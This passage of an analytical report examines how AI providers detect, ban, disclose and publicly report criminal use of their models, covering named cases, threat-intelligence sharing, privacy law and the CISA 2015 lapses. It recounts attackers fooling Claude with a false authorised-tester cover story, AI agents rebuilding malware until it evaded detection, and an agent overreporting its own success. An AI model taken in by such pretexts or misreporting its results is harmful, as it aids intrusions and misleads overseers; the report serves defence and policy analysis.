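Multiplying ranks the fraudster first and gives the self-spreading program no risk, while adding ranks the program first. Even if investigators lowered the program's impact to zero because nobody had used it, it would still score 9 and rank above the fraudster.

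A drawback of adding is that a genuine researcher who built the same program in a closed laboratory could also score 15. The score is therefore good for deciding which accounts a person should look at first, but bad for deciding which to ban. Guru and colleagues present it as a measure of how concerning a case is and don't claim that it predicts whether an attack will work.

### Four attackers who could pass for testers

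The table compares GTG-1002 with three other attackers that Anthropic has described.

| Case | Attacker | Known harm | Time to detection | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, August 2025 | One criminal | Extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month | Unknown | Banned the accounts, began building a special classifier, shared technical traces |
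| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | About 30 organisations attacked, a handful breached | Within two weeks | Banned accounts over ten days, notified affected organisations where appropriate, improved classifiers |
| GTG-20006, September 2026 | Group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence | More than 20 organisations targeted; emails, drone software and over 300,000 identity records stolen | Unknown | Disrupted the activity, strengthened safeguards, shared intelligence where appropriate |
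| GTG-10007, September 2026 | Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records stolen | Unknown | Banned the accounts, added monitoring for related activity |

The extortionist in the August 2025 case gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the user as an authorised security tester for companies with support contracts. Much of the early work fitted that story, since testers also scan for weak remote-access systems and try to break into them. But the extortionist then had Claude study the victims' finances to work out how much they could pay, and write ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services.

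Anthropic found this campaign by hunting for threats, as it did the nine-month one in Vietnam. *Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies* (Cawley, 2025) reports that the company banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. Anthropic then built a new detection method so that its standard checks would catch similar behaviour, which suggests those checks had missed it the first time.

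*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that GTG-20006's activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic doesn't mention a cover story in this case, but many of the tasks would have looked normal for a red team. Red teams also register misleading web addresses, send fake emails and check whether security software detects their tools. GTG-20006 had automated these checks, and when a security product detected its malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

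The group's choice of targets was more revealing than the number, since a large testing firm can easily have 20 clients. The group went after Ukrainian officials, stole the mailboxes of companies that make drone parts, and attacked hotel guests through the hotels' wifi. It also took over people's WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations in bulk. A ministry that hires someone to test its network can't give them permission to read a former official's private messages.

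The Changsha group was probably the hardest to recognise. Anthropic says that two of the operators were undergraduates, while CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* goes further and describes the group's exploit research as the work of two Chinese undergraduates. One of the two students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. The group used Claude to look for flaws in security products and tried its exploits on copies in its own laboratory, as an honest vulnerability researcher would. One line of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

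The group kept its working exploits in a private collection. Even that is weak evidence of a crime, since a researcher may keep exploits private while preparing a report. But separately, the group tried to break into the same kinds of network equipment at government organisations and stole students' personal data from an education company. An investigator who saw only the laboratory work might reasonably have left the group alone, so the case depended on linking that work to the attacks.

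### An extortionist who claimed bug bounties

One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic reports this as the attacker's claim, so the payments may not have happened. The attacker also seems to have read other people's bounty reports to learn about targets.

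If the claim is true, this person could have shown a provider real evidence of useful security work. Such evidence may help a customer get approved, but it shouldn't end an investigation. The investigator should check what the bounty programme allowed and compare the date of the report with what the customer did before and afterwards. Programmes typically let a researcher prove a flaw exists using as little data as possible, but they don't allow anyone to copy all the customer records and demand money for them.

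The case also shows that the provider has to judge the activity as well as the customer, because the same person may do permitted work for a company and also steal from it.

### What a ban achieves

A ban takes away the model, but the attacker keeps everything the model has already helped to obtain. GTG-1002 seems to have passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. The Changsha group still has any exploits it saved. Anthropic's ban didn't affect one surveillance system because its operators could also run it on models on their own machines, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. A ban also doesn't remove an intruder from a hospital's network, and the hospital may not know the intruder is there.

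Attackers can also come back with a new account or a stolen key. Some of the groups Anthropic caught in 2026 used publicly available attack frameworks, which provide much of the software needed to run an AI agent against a target. These groups could probably rebuild their operations around another provider's model fairly quickly. A critic in *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware* called account bans an "ineffective game of cybersecurity Whack-a-Mole".

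Whether that is fair depends mostly on how fast the provider is. Suppose an attacker needs one day to return after each ban.

| Time the provider takes to catch the attacker | Share of days with access to the model |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% |
| 3 days | 75% |
| 1 day | 50% |
| 2 hours | 8% |

A ban is little more than a nuisance to an attacker who has already used the model for two weeks. An attacker banned after two hours can hardly get anything done, although that may still be enough time for one quick theft. Identity checks can also help by making it harder to return. If a new account takes a week to set up instead of a day, an attacker whom the provider catches after three days can use the model only 30% of the time.

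A ban hurts an attacker more when the model was doing most of the attacker's work. Graham estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team for GTG-1002, with one human operator in charge. Losing Claude would hurt the group badly if no other model were as good, but only briefly if the group could switch to one that was. Each time a banned attacker returns, investigators also get another chance to recognise its tools, habits and targets.

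Even a ban with a small effect is usually worthwhile. Unlike refusing a whole class of questions, banning someone the evidence clearly identifies as an attacker hurts no honest customer. If the evidence is doubtful, the provider should suspend only the risky work until the customer responds. Once the provider is sure, it has no good reason to keep helping just because a competitor might. If the attacker moves to a competitor, that company will have to investigate from scratch unless somebody tells it what to look for.

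## Sharing threat intelligence and warning victims

A provider that bans an attacker may know enough to stop the same person elsewhere. Threat intelligence is organised information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, and companies have traded it for decades. Most of it comes from the targets of attacks, where somebody finds malware on a computer and traces it back, but an AI provider may also have the instructions the attacker gave the model.

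### What the provider knows

When Anthropic investigated GTG-20006, the group it links to Russian intelligence, it found targets in the group's plans and scouting as well as in its live attacks. A provider with that kind of evidence can warn an organisation before anyone breaks in. Anthropic could also see tools the group was still developing, including a platform for stealing email from cloud accounts. Security companies can discover a lot without seeing any prompts, and in July 2026 Microsoft described the group's method of attacking hotel guests, but these companies usually can't discover a tool until somebody uses it.

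The provider knows much less about what happens outside the conversation. It may not see whether the attacker later used a stolen password, and an agent's reports of its own success can be wrong, as they often were in the GTG-1002 case.

A victim needs to know when the intruder got in, which accounts and machines the intruder used, and what data was taken. Another AI provider needs details that would help it recognise the same customer, such as internet addresses, unusual tools and the wording that got past safeguards. A security company can use indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an address or a file's fingerprint, to protect all its clients. Fingerprints of GTG-20006's malware would have gone out of date quickly because AI agents kept rebuilding it, so a description of its behaviour would have been more useful. The police need the suspect's identity, payment records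 and unaltered logs.

No recipient needs the whole file. The victim doesn't need the suspect's card number, and a rival provider can usually find the suspect without knowing which hospital was the target.

### One disclosure from start to finish

Suppose a provider finds that a customer has used an agent to break into three unpatched file-transfer servers belonging to a US hospital, a US accounting firm and a German machinery maker. The agent's settings also list a rival provider's model.

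The investigators first check the agent's report against the raw results of its commands. The agent reported stealing files from all three servers, but the copy from the accounting firm failed. It did take patient records from the hospital, where the intruder still has access, and staff records from the machinery maker. The investigators also confirm who owns each server, since an internet address may belong to a hosting company.

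They still can't rule out an authorised test, but now they can ask the owner. A call to the hospital will settle the question if the caller reaches somebody senior enough to know about any test.

Next, the investigators write a separate version for each recipient and remove whatever that recipient doesn't need. They delete patients' names, working passwords and any conversations unrelated to the attack. They can tell the hospital which of its accounts the intruder used without sending the passwords.

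Each version carries a label that limits who may receive it. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. RED is for the named individuals only, AMBER+STRICT for the recipient's organisation, AMBER for the organisation and any of its clients who need to know, GREEN for a wider community such as a sector, and CLEAR for everyone.

| Recipient | What it receives | What the provider leaves out | Label |
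|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Time of entry, accounts used, files copied, warning that the intruder is still inside | Other victims, suspect's identity | AMBER |
| Machinery maker | Time of entry, accounts used, staff records copied | Other victims, suspect's identity | AMBER |
| Accounting firm | Time of entry, flaw used, evidence that the copying failed | Other victims, suspect's identity | AMBER |
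| US and German cyber agencies | Technical traces, names of victims in their own country | Stolen files, victims in the other country | AMBER+STRICT |
| Rival provider | Addresses, tools and habits that identify the suspect's accounts | Victims' names, full conversations | AMBER+STRICT |
| Health-sector sharing centre | Technical traces and advice on closing the flaw | All names | GREEN |
| Police | Preserved records, so far as the law allows | Other customers' data | Set by legal process |

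The provider should phone the hospital first, because the intruder may be reading the hospital's email and an urgent message from an unfamiliar AI company looks like a scam. The caller should find the number independently and offer a reference that the hospital can check with the national agency. AMBER lets the hospital share the warning with its clients, but the hospital will also need to show it to the contractors who repair its systems, so the notice should explicitly allow that.

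The provider then calls the other two victims, bans the account and alerts the rival at about the same time. Otherwise the suspect can carry on with the rival's model that afternoon. The rival may find more accounts, or a fourth victim that it can warn directly.

The machinery maker needs precise information because the call may start a legal deadline. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. The notice should separate what the provider has confirmed from what it suspects, so that the company can tell when the deadline began.

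The provider records what it sent, to whom, when and on what legal basis, along with any replies. If an address it shared turns out to belong to an innocent company, the provider can use this record to send a correction to everyone who received that address. It can also use the record to check how long each victim waited for a call.

Real cases can be much larger. Anthropic reports that a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied over 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens covering more than 40 organisations. A provider can't call everyone in time, so it should call the software company, which may be able to cancel all the tokens at once and knows how to reach its customers. The provider should also follow up, because the company has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

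### What the existing channels have carried

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic directly notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. In its general account of the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners, again "where appropriate". Readers can't tell from this wording how many victims were notified or how long they waited.

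The US government shares technical traces mainly through the Automated Indicator Sharing program, which sends them from machine to machine. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the program mostly distributes indicators from government agencies, though companies can contribute too. Thousands of networks can use an automated feed to block a known bad address, but a hospital can't learn from it what an intruder was planning.

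The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the program, has been sending fewer alerts. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence, blamed lower staffing and funding (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The White House has also left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force might struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November the task force was still discussing how to encourage these operators to report AI-powered attacks (Reuters, via EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). A separate federal group brings together AI developers and essential services, but it deals with software flaws rather than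 attackers, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

Sector sharing centres collect warnings for one industry or level of government and pass them to members. They are a sensible way to reach small organisations, which are more likely to trust a centre they already know. In the clearest recent link between a centre and an AI provider, the provider supplies tools instead of threat intelligence. State and local governments and their sharing centre, MS-ISAC, are piloting OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, so even a good warning may reach an office where nobody is free to act on it.

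AI companies can also share with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but neither document describes a case in which one member's tip led another to ban an attacker.

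The agreement may not even cover the suspect in the invented case. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. That probably covers somebody who uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital, but it may not cover somebody who does so with ordinary-looking requests, because the threat is to the hospital and the model works as designed. The agreement also covers dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking, but that information is about what models can do, not who is using them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) called in April for AI companies to share patterns of abuse, indicators and attackers' tactics faster, through the Forum or something similar. The members should explicitly add criminal use of their models to the agreement. They also plan to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, which would help because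 a banned attacker can just as easily move to one of those.

Anthropic's work with Verizon and MITRE, the organisation that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, is slower and reaches more people. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches included some results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that they were in talks with MITRE about extending ATT&CK, which has no entries for an AI agent that chooses its own next step or runs a whole attack without a person. A shared name for that behaviour would let companies compare cases. Because the study is anonymised, defenders can use it to plan but not to warn anyone about a particular intruder.

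### Privacy law and police demands

A provider can't always pass on what it knows. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what certain online services may reveal about their customers' messages. How far the law applies to conversations with an AI model is unsettled, so a cautious provider will assume it might apply. The law has exceptions, including one for disclosures needed to protect the service itself and one for telling the government about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The emergency exception might cover an intruder who can switch off a hospital's equipment, but it wouldn't cover a theft of tax files.

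European law is often stricter about technical traces, because an internet address can count as personal data. Under the GDPR, protecting networks can be a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as necessary. That limit is another reason to send the rival a few of the suspect's addresses and habits instead of their whole history.

The police can also demand records with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on what they want. The provider should check that the demand is genuine, hand over only what it covers, and tell the customer unless the law or a court forbids it. Emergency requests need checking too. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged such requests. In the invented case, German police may need help from US authorities to get the conversations, because US law limits what an American company can give a foreign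 government.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove some of these doubts. The Act lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise forbid it (govinfo). The company must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Companies that receive an indicator must respect the sender's lawful restrictions, so a label such as AMBER can be legally binding. Section 1505 requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act (govinfo). WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing under the Act doesn't waive legal privilege, and that the government has limited power to use shared information for regulatory enforcement.

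That last protection addresses the Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing out to competitors. Without it, a provider already facing a state's lawsuit might hesitate to admit that its model had helped an intruder. But the limit on state enforcement covers only lawful activity, so it doesn't excuse a provider that has broken the law.

The Act also lets competitors exchange threat indicators without breaking antitrust law. It doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. Providers can therefore tell each other what an attack looks like, but agreeing on a list of people to refuse service would be much riskier.

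The Act covers less than an AI provider might want. Its definition of an indicator clearly includes an address used to attack the hospital, but not a suspect's entire chat history. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add things such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The definitions also exclude foreign governments, so the Act doesn't protect the message to Germany's cyber agency.

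The hospital has no right to a warning either. The Act removes some of a provider's reasons not to share information, but it creates no legal reason to share. Companies face no liability under it for withholding information (govinfo).

The Act's protections have also been unreliable. The Act lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it retroactively on 3 February, until 30 September (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again, but Congress had not yet passed the bill (Matishak, 2026,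 *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Most of the politicians involved want a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted on adding limits on government pressure over online speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

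According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, a lapse doesn't forbid sharing but does remove the special protections. So far the practical effect seems modest. Daniel hadn't seen "too much change" among companies that already shared, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones. AI providers are fairly new to this work, so they may be among those most affected. A provider's lawyers should decide in advance what it will still send during a lapse, so that victims don't have to wait. Telling the hospital about its own server is probably the last thing a provider should stop doing, since the privacy and competition risks are small.

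### When sharing could do harm

If a provider mistakes an innocent researcher for an attacker, sharing the name can spread the mistake to other companies. Suppose a provider names 200 suspects a year to five rivals and is right about 95% of them. Ten innocent people could lose access to six companies' models instead of one. The provider should normally share the behaviour and technical traces, and name a person only when the evidence is strong and the recipient needs the name. Each rival should investigate its own accounts before banning anyone. If the original provider reverses a ban on appeal, it should tell everyone it alerted.

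Sharing through the US government can also disadvantage other countries. OpenAI's April plan proposes a government-led hub for sharing threat information in real time. A German company might reasonably worry that American agencies, some of which spy, would learn about its weaknesses first. The provider can reduce this problem by telling the victim before any government, then telling the victim's national agency no later than the American one. This rule needs exceptions. If the victims are dissidents and their own government is the suspect, the provider should warn them without telling their national agency.

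An attacker who works for the provider's own government would be a much harder case. The government might order the provider to keep quiet, and the provider might want to even without an order. The provider should at least publish its policy on this, so that foreign customers know how far they can rely on its warnings.

The police may object that a warning will ruin their investigation. If the hospital suddenly changes all its passwords, the intruder will notice and may destroy evidence. A delay of a few hours can be reasonable when the intruder is only looking around and the police are about to act. It is much harder to justify while the intruder is stealing patient records, because the hospital bears the loss and has no say in the decision. The police should make any request for delay in writing, with an end time, and the provider should refuse it if waiting would endanger patients. Coordinating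 with the rival also helps, since a ban by one company can alert the suspect before the other has saved its records.

### The August 2026 open letter

The open letter that OpenAI organised in August discusses sharing at length. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and TechInformed later counted more than 150. The letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, sets out what organisations, security companies, governments and frontier AI companies should do, but signing it does not commit a company to any of this. It contains no deadlines, sums of money or means of checking whether anyone has acted.

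The requests are mostly sensible. Security companies should share threat intelligence and judge their progress by how many organisations they protect and how fast they contain attacks. Governments should strengthen existing channels and fund services that can't afford to defend themselves. The request to AI companies is weaker on this subject because it mentions neither rival AI companies nor the victims of a particular attack. It covers only sharing tools, advice and "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers.

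The letter may still do some good, because a hospital's managers can show it to their board when they ask for money, and a customer can ask a signatory what it has done since August. OpenAI has since promised subsidised help for defenders, but the letter doesn't oblige anyone else to do the same. The AI companies could turn it into a commitment by promising to call a confirmed victim within 24 hours and publishing how often they do so.

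## Publishing reports of disrupted misuse

A provider can warn the victims it knows about and the companies it shares intelligence with, but most defenders are in neither group. It can reach the rest with a disruption report, a public account of misuse it found and stopped. Customers and legislators rely on these reports too, because hardly anyone outside a provider can see how people misuse its models.

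### From five hacking groups to regular reports

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI had closed their accounts. The groups mostly wanted help with research, translation, code and deceptive emails. OpenAI thought its models gave them little they couldn't get from ordinary tools.

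OpenAI then published collections of cases every few months. The June 2025 collection had ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) had eight. Most were about scams and influence campaigns, and none were about breaking into a network. Since then the company has mostly published single cases. Its latest report, from 8 October, covers two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

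Google published its first report on the subject in January 2025 and updated it that November with the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), named after the Google Threat Intelligence Group. Four more issues followed in 2026. In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Because Google owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for victims, it can describe attacks that used other companies' models. According to CyberInsider, the September issue describes a criminal who built and launched a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

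Anthropic has published fewer but longer reports. It assigned numbers to at least 39 groups in its September 2026 report, which covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to weapons development.

Microsoft, which helped start the practice, has mostly published general security research rather than a regular series about misuse of its own AI services. Meta has long reported networks of fake accounts on its social media platforms but has published little about criminals using its AI models. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba seem to have no comparable series. Claude may appear in more headlines about criminal misuse because Anthropic publishes more reports, not because criminals prefer it.

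### How investigators put a report together

Investigators first choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its September cases were the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse." That is a sensible way to choose cases for a warning, since defenders gain little from reading about another ordinary phishing email.

They then decide how much to claim about who was responsible. Evidence that a user writes in Persian and uses a VPN to hide may point to a country, but identifying an organisation takes more evidence, and showing that a government gave the orders takes more still. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI named no organisation behind the Iranian campaign but saw signs linking the Russian one to Politology, a reported successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations. A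 month earlier, Anthropic had linked a different campaign, in the Central African Republic, to the same organisation. The two findings support each other a little, though OpenAI's investigators could have read Anthropic's report first.

Estimating how much the AI helped is harder, because investigators have to guess what the attackers would have done without it. Anthropic calls the extra harm the AI adds "uplift" and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Suppose a model does the work of ten people. An intelligence agency could have hired ten people, but a lone hacktivist probably couldn't, so the model adds far more harm in the hacktivist's case.

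An honest report will sometimes show that the AI did very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, and OpenAI's models had not written the site's content (Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*).

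### What to leave out

A report can teach attackers as well as defenders. The riskiest details are the prompts that got past a model's safeguards and the design of the software that ran the attack. A hospital can block a malicious address without knowing either. Other AI providers need the prompts, but they can get them privately.

Anthropic left the biological agents, institutions and countries out of its five biology cases in September, according to The Next Web. It gave more detail in its hacking cases, describing several automated workflows step by step and naming a public attack framework that some of the groups had used. Naming the framework helps defenders recognise it but also shows novices what to download. Most capable attackers would already know about it, so the harm is probably small.

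When investigators explain how they caught an attacker, they also show other attackers what to avoid. Anthropic has cited GTG-1002's Chinese office hours and holidays as evidence, so another group can now work at weekends to avoid leaving the same pattern. This is a fair reason to keep some evidence private, though readers then can't judge as well whether the attribution is right.

The people in a report deserve some protection too. Anthropic named the company where one student in the Changsha group had interned and another company where the student was interviewing, and someone who knew the student might recognise them. Those details don't help defenders, and if Anthropic had made a mistake, an innocent person would find it very hard to clear their name.

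### Eight things to check

Readers can judge a report by checking the period covered, the number of accounts the provider acted on, how it chose the cases, the indicators of compromise, its confidence in the attribution, what happened to the victims, its own failures, and any outside confirmation.

Vague figures in misuse reports can lead to mistakes. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* summarised Anthropic's November 2025 report as claiming that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had counted about 30 targets and "a handful" of breaches. An exact number of breaches would have made that error less likely.

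| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Google, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | One campaign, detected in mid-September 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Iranian articles from July 2025 to October 2026; Russian activity in 2026 | Recent months, following a September issue |
| Accounts acted on | No total | Totals for some cases, such as 5,380 in one campaign to copy Claude | Two clusters | Includes attacks using other companies' models, where Google has no accounts to close |
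| Selection rule | Believed to be the first of its kind | "Most notable and novel" cases | Campaigns using false organisations or journalists | Trends that Google's analysts picked out |
| Indicators | None published | Addresses and domains for several hacking groups | Names the false research centre but not the outlets that ran the Iranian articles | Google also sells threat data to customers |
| Attribution | Firm: a Chinese state-sponsored group | Varies from "suspected" to "consistent with public reporting" | Possible link to one Russian organisation; no Iranian one named | A general threat rating, which identifies nobody |
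| Outcome for victims | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Number of victims and type of stolen data in many cases | Nearly 100 articles published; some false claims drew official denials | Espionage and supply-chain incidents |
| Provider's failures | A cover story fooled Claude | Attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks | Operators used VPNs to evade the block on Russia | Emphasis on Google's safeguards |
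| Outside confirmation | None published with the report | Outside researchers identified people in one case; Microsoft described one attack method separately | Public articles and fact-checks | The series draws on Mandiant's work with victims, but Google owns Mandiant |

Anthropic's second report is clearly better than its first. A hospital could check its own records against the published addresses. Readers also don't have to take every case on trust, because outside researchers at INPACT and All Eyes On Wagner, who gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African case, independently confirmed who was involved. But Anthropic seldom disclosed how long an attacker had used Claude before anyone noticed. It was also careless about the period the report covers, giving it as eight months in the introduction and six in the hacking section, though December to August is nine.

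OpenAI was careful in describing what its models had contributed. In most cases it had not seen the Russian operators use them to create campaign material, and the operators mainly wanted help with internal reports to a superior (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)). Google's report takes a wider view, which is useful for spotting trends but makes it a poor guide to how well Google polices its own model, Gemini.

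OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which rates influence campaigns from one to six by how far they spread. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a five, its first rating that high, while Anthropic gave the Central African one a four. Providers have no shared scale like this for hacking, so readers can't easily compare one company's "sophisticated" intrusion with another's.

### The dispute over the November 2025 report

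Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's November 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise and nothing defenders could act on. He also thought the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to give them to the public.

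Klein's reply doesn't help an organisation outside those circles. Beaumont's second point slightly weakens his first, because fingerprints of common tools would have added nothing to existing detections. But the attackers' internet addresses would still have let any organisation search its records for visits from them. Anthropic has since published such addresses for other groups, which suggests Beaumont was right to ask for them.

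The other main complaint concerned autonomy. Anthropic estimated from the volume, speed and pattern of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, he asked why the models gave the attackers 90% of what they wanted. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that he wanted to see logs.

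Tentler seems to have misread the figure, which was Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests that succeeded. Claude could do 90% of the work and still fail against most of its targets, as it did. The figure was easy to misread because Anthropic never defined a unit of work. In its example of an exploit, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human's share would be between about 1% and 14%, yet Anthropic put it at 10 to 20% of "total effort".

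None of these percentages seems to include the work of building the attack software. Klein said people had done that work and called it the hardest part. He also told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic" and that Claude had to wait for a human to review its results before moving from scouting to testing. Anthropic's full report included these human approvals, but its summary emphasised that the attack was "largely executed without human intervention". Its first announcement also gave Claude's speed as thousands of requests per second, a figure the company soon corrected.

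Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for much more detail, including prompts, code samples and failures. She wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often humans had stepped in or how reliable the results were. Anthropic could have published the failure rates without helping any attacker, but prompts are better shared in private.

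Later evidence shows that a model can do most of an intrusion. Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Irregular's testers saw GPT-6 Astra complete long attack scenarios. Anthropic's own September cases include agents that attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. This evidence doesn't confirm the 80 to 90% figure for a campaign in 2025. Outsiders could check that figure only with the logs Tentler wanted.

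Beaumont was right about the techniques. Anthropic agreed in November that the group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and in September it described the newer attacks as "familiar". It argued that the change was in cost, because AI now does work that used to need a team. It also noted that a human had directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy, which made the headlines in 2025, is therefore a poor measure of harm.

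The attribution to China remains harder to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups but said he couldn't reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model instead of a private one, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that spies want a capable model and accept some risk of losing the account. Anthropic has since caught another group using Claude, which it links to Russian intelligence.

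### Whether the reports are advertising

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the November 2025 report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Anthropic did end the report by advising security teams to try AI for defence, which it sells. Customers who read that Claude did the work of a whole hacking team also learn how capable it is.

Google's latest report gives the charge more support. Google announced it in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) and used the page description to invite readers to see how its product, Google AI Threat Defense, can protect them. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defense". Hultquist also said the attacks used no groundbreaking methods and mostly exploited problems that nobody had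 fixed. For many hospitals, the obvious response is to install patches, which doesn't require a new product.

A provider can also serve its interests by choosing which cases to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. Some of the posts opposed data centres, which OpenAI needs, so it benefits if that opposition looks foreign. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* noted that the campaign had achieved "basically nothing". Even if the accounts were Chinese, publicising a campaign that almost nobody noticed could cast unfair suspicion on residents with real objections.

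A commercial motive doesn't make the findings false. Readers can put more trust in statements that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's admissions that a cover story had fooled Claude and that Claude had invented results. They can also look for sources with no commercial interest. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers listed by the Burke Institute said it had falsely claimed a connection with them.

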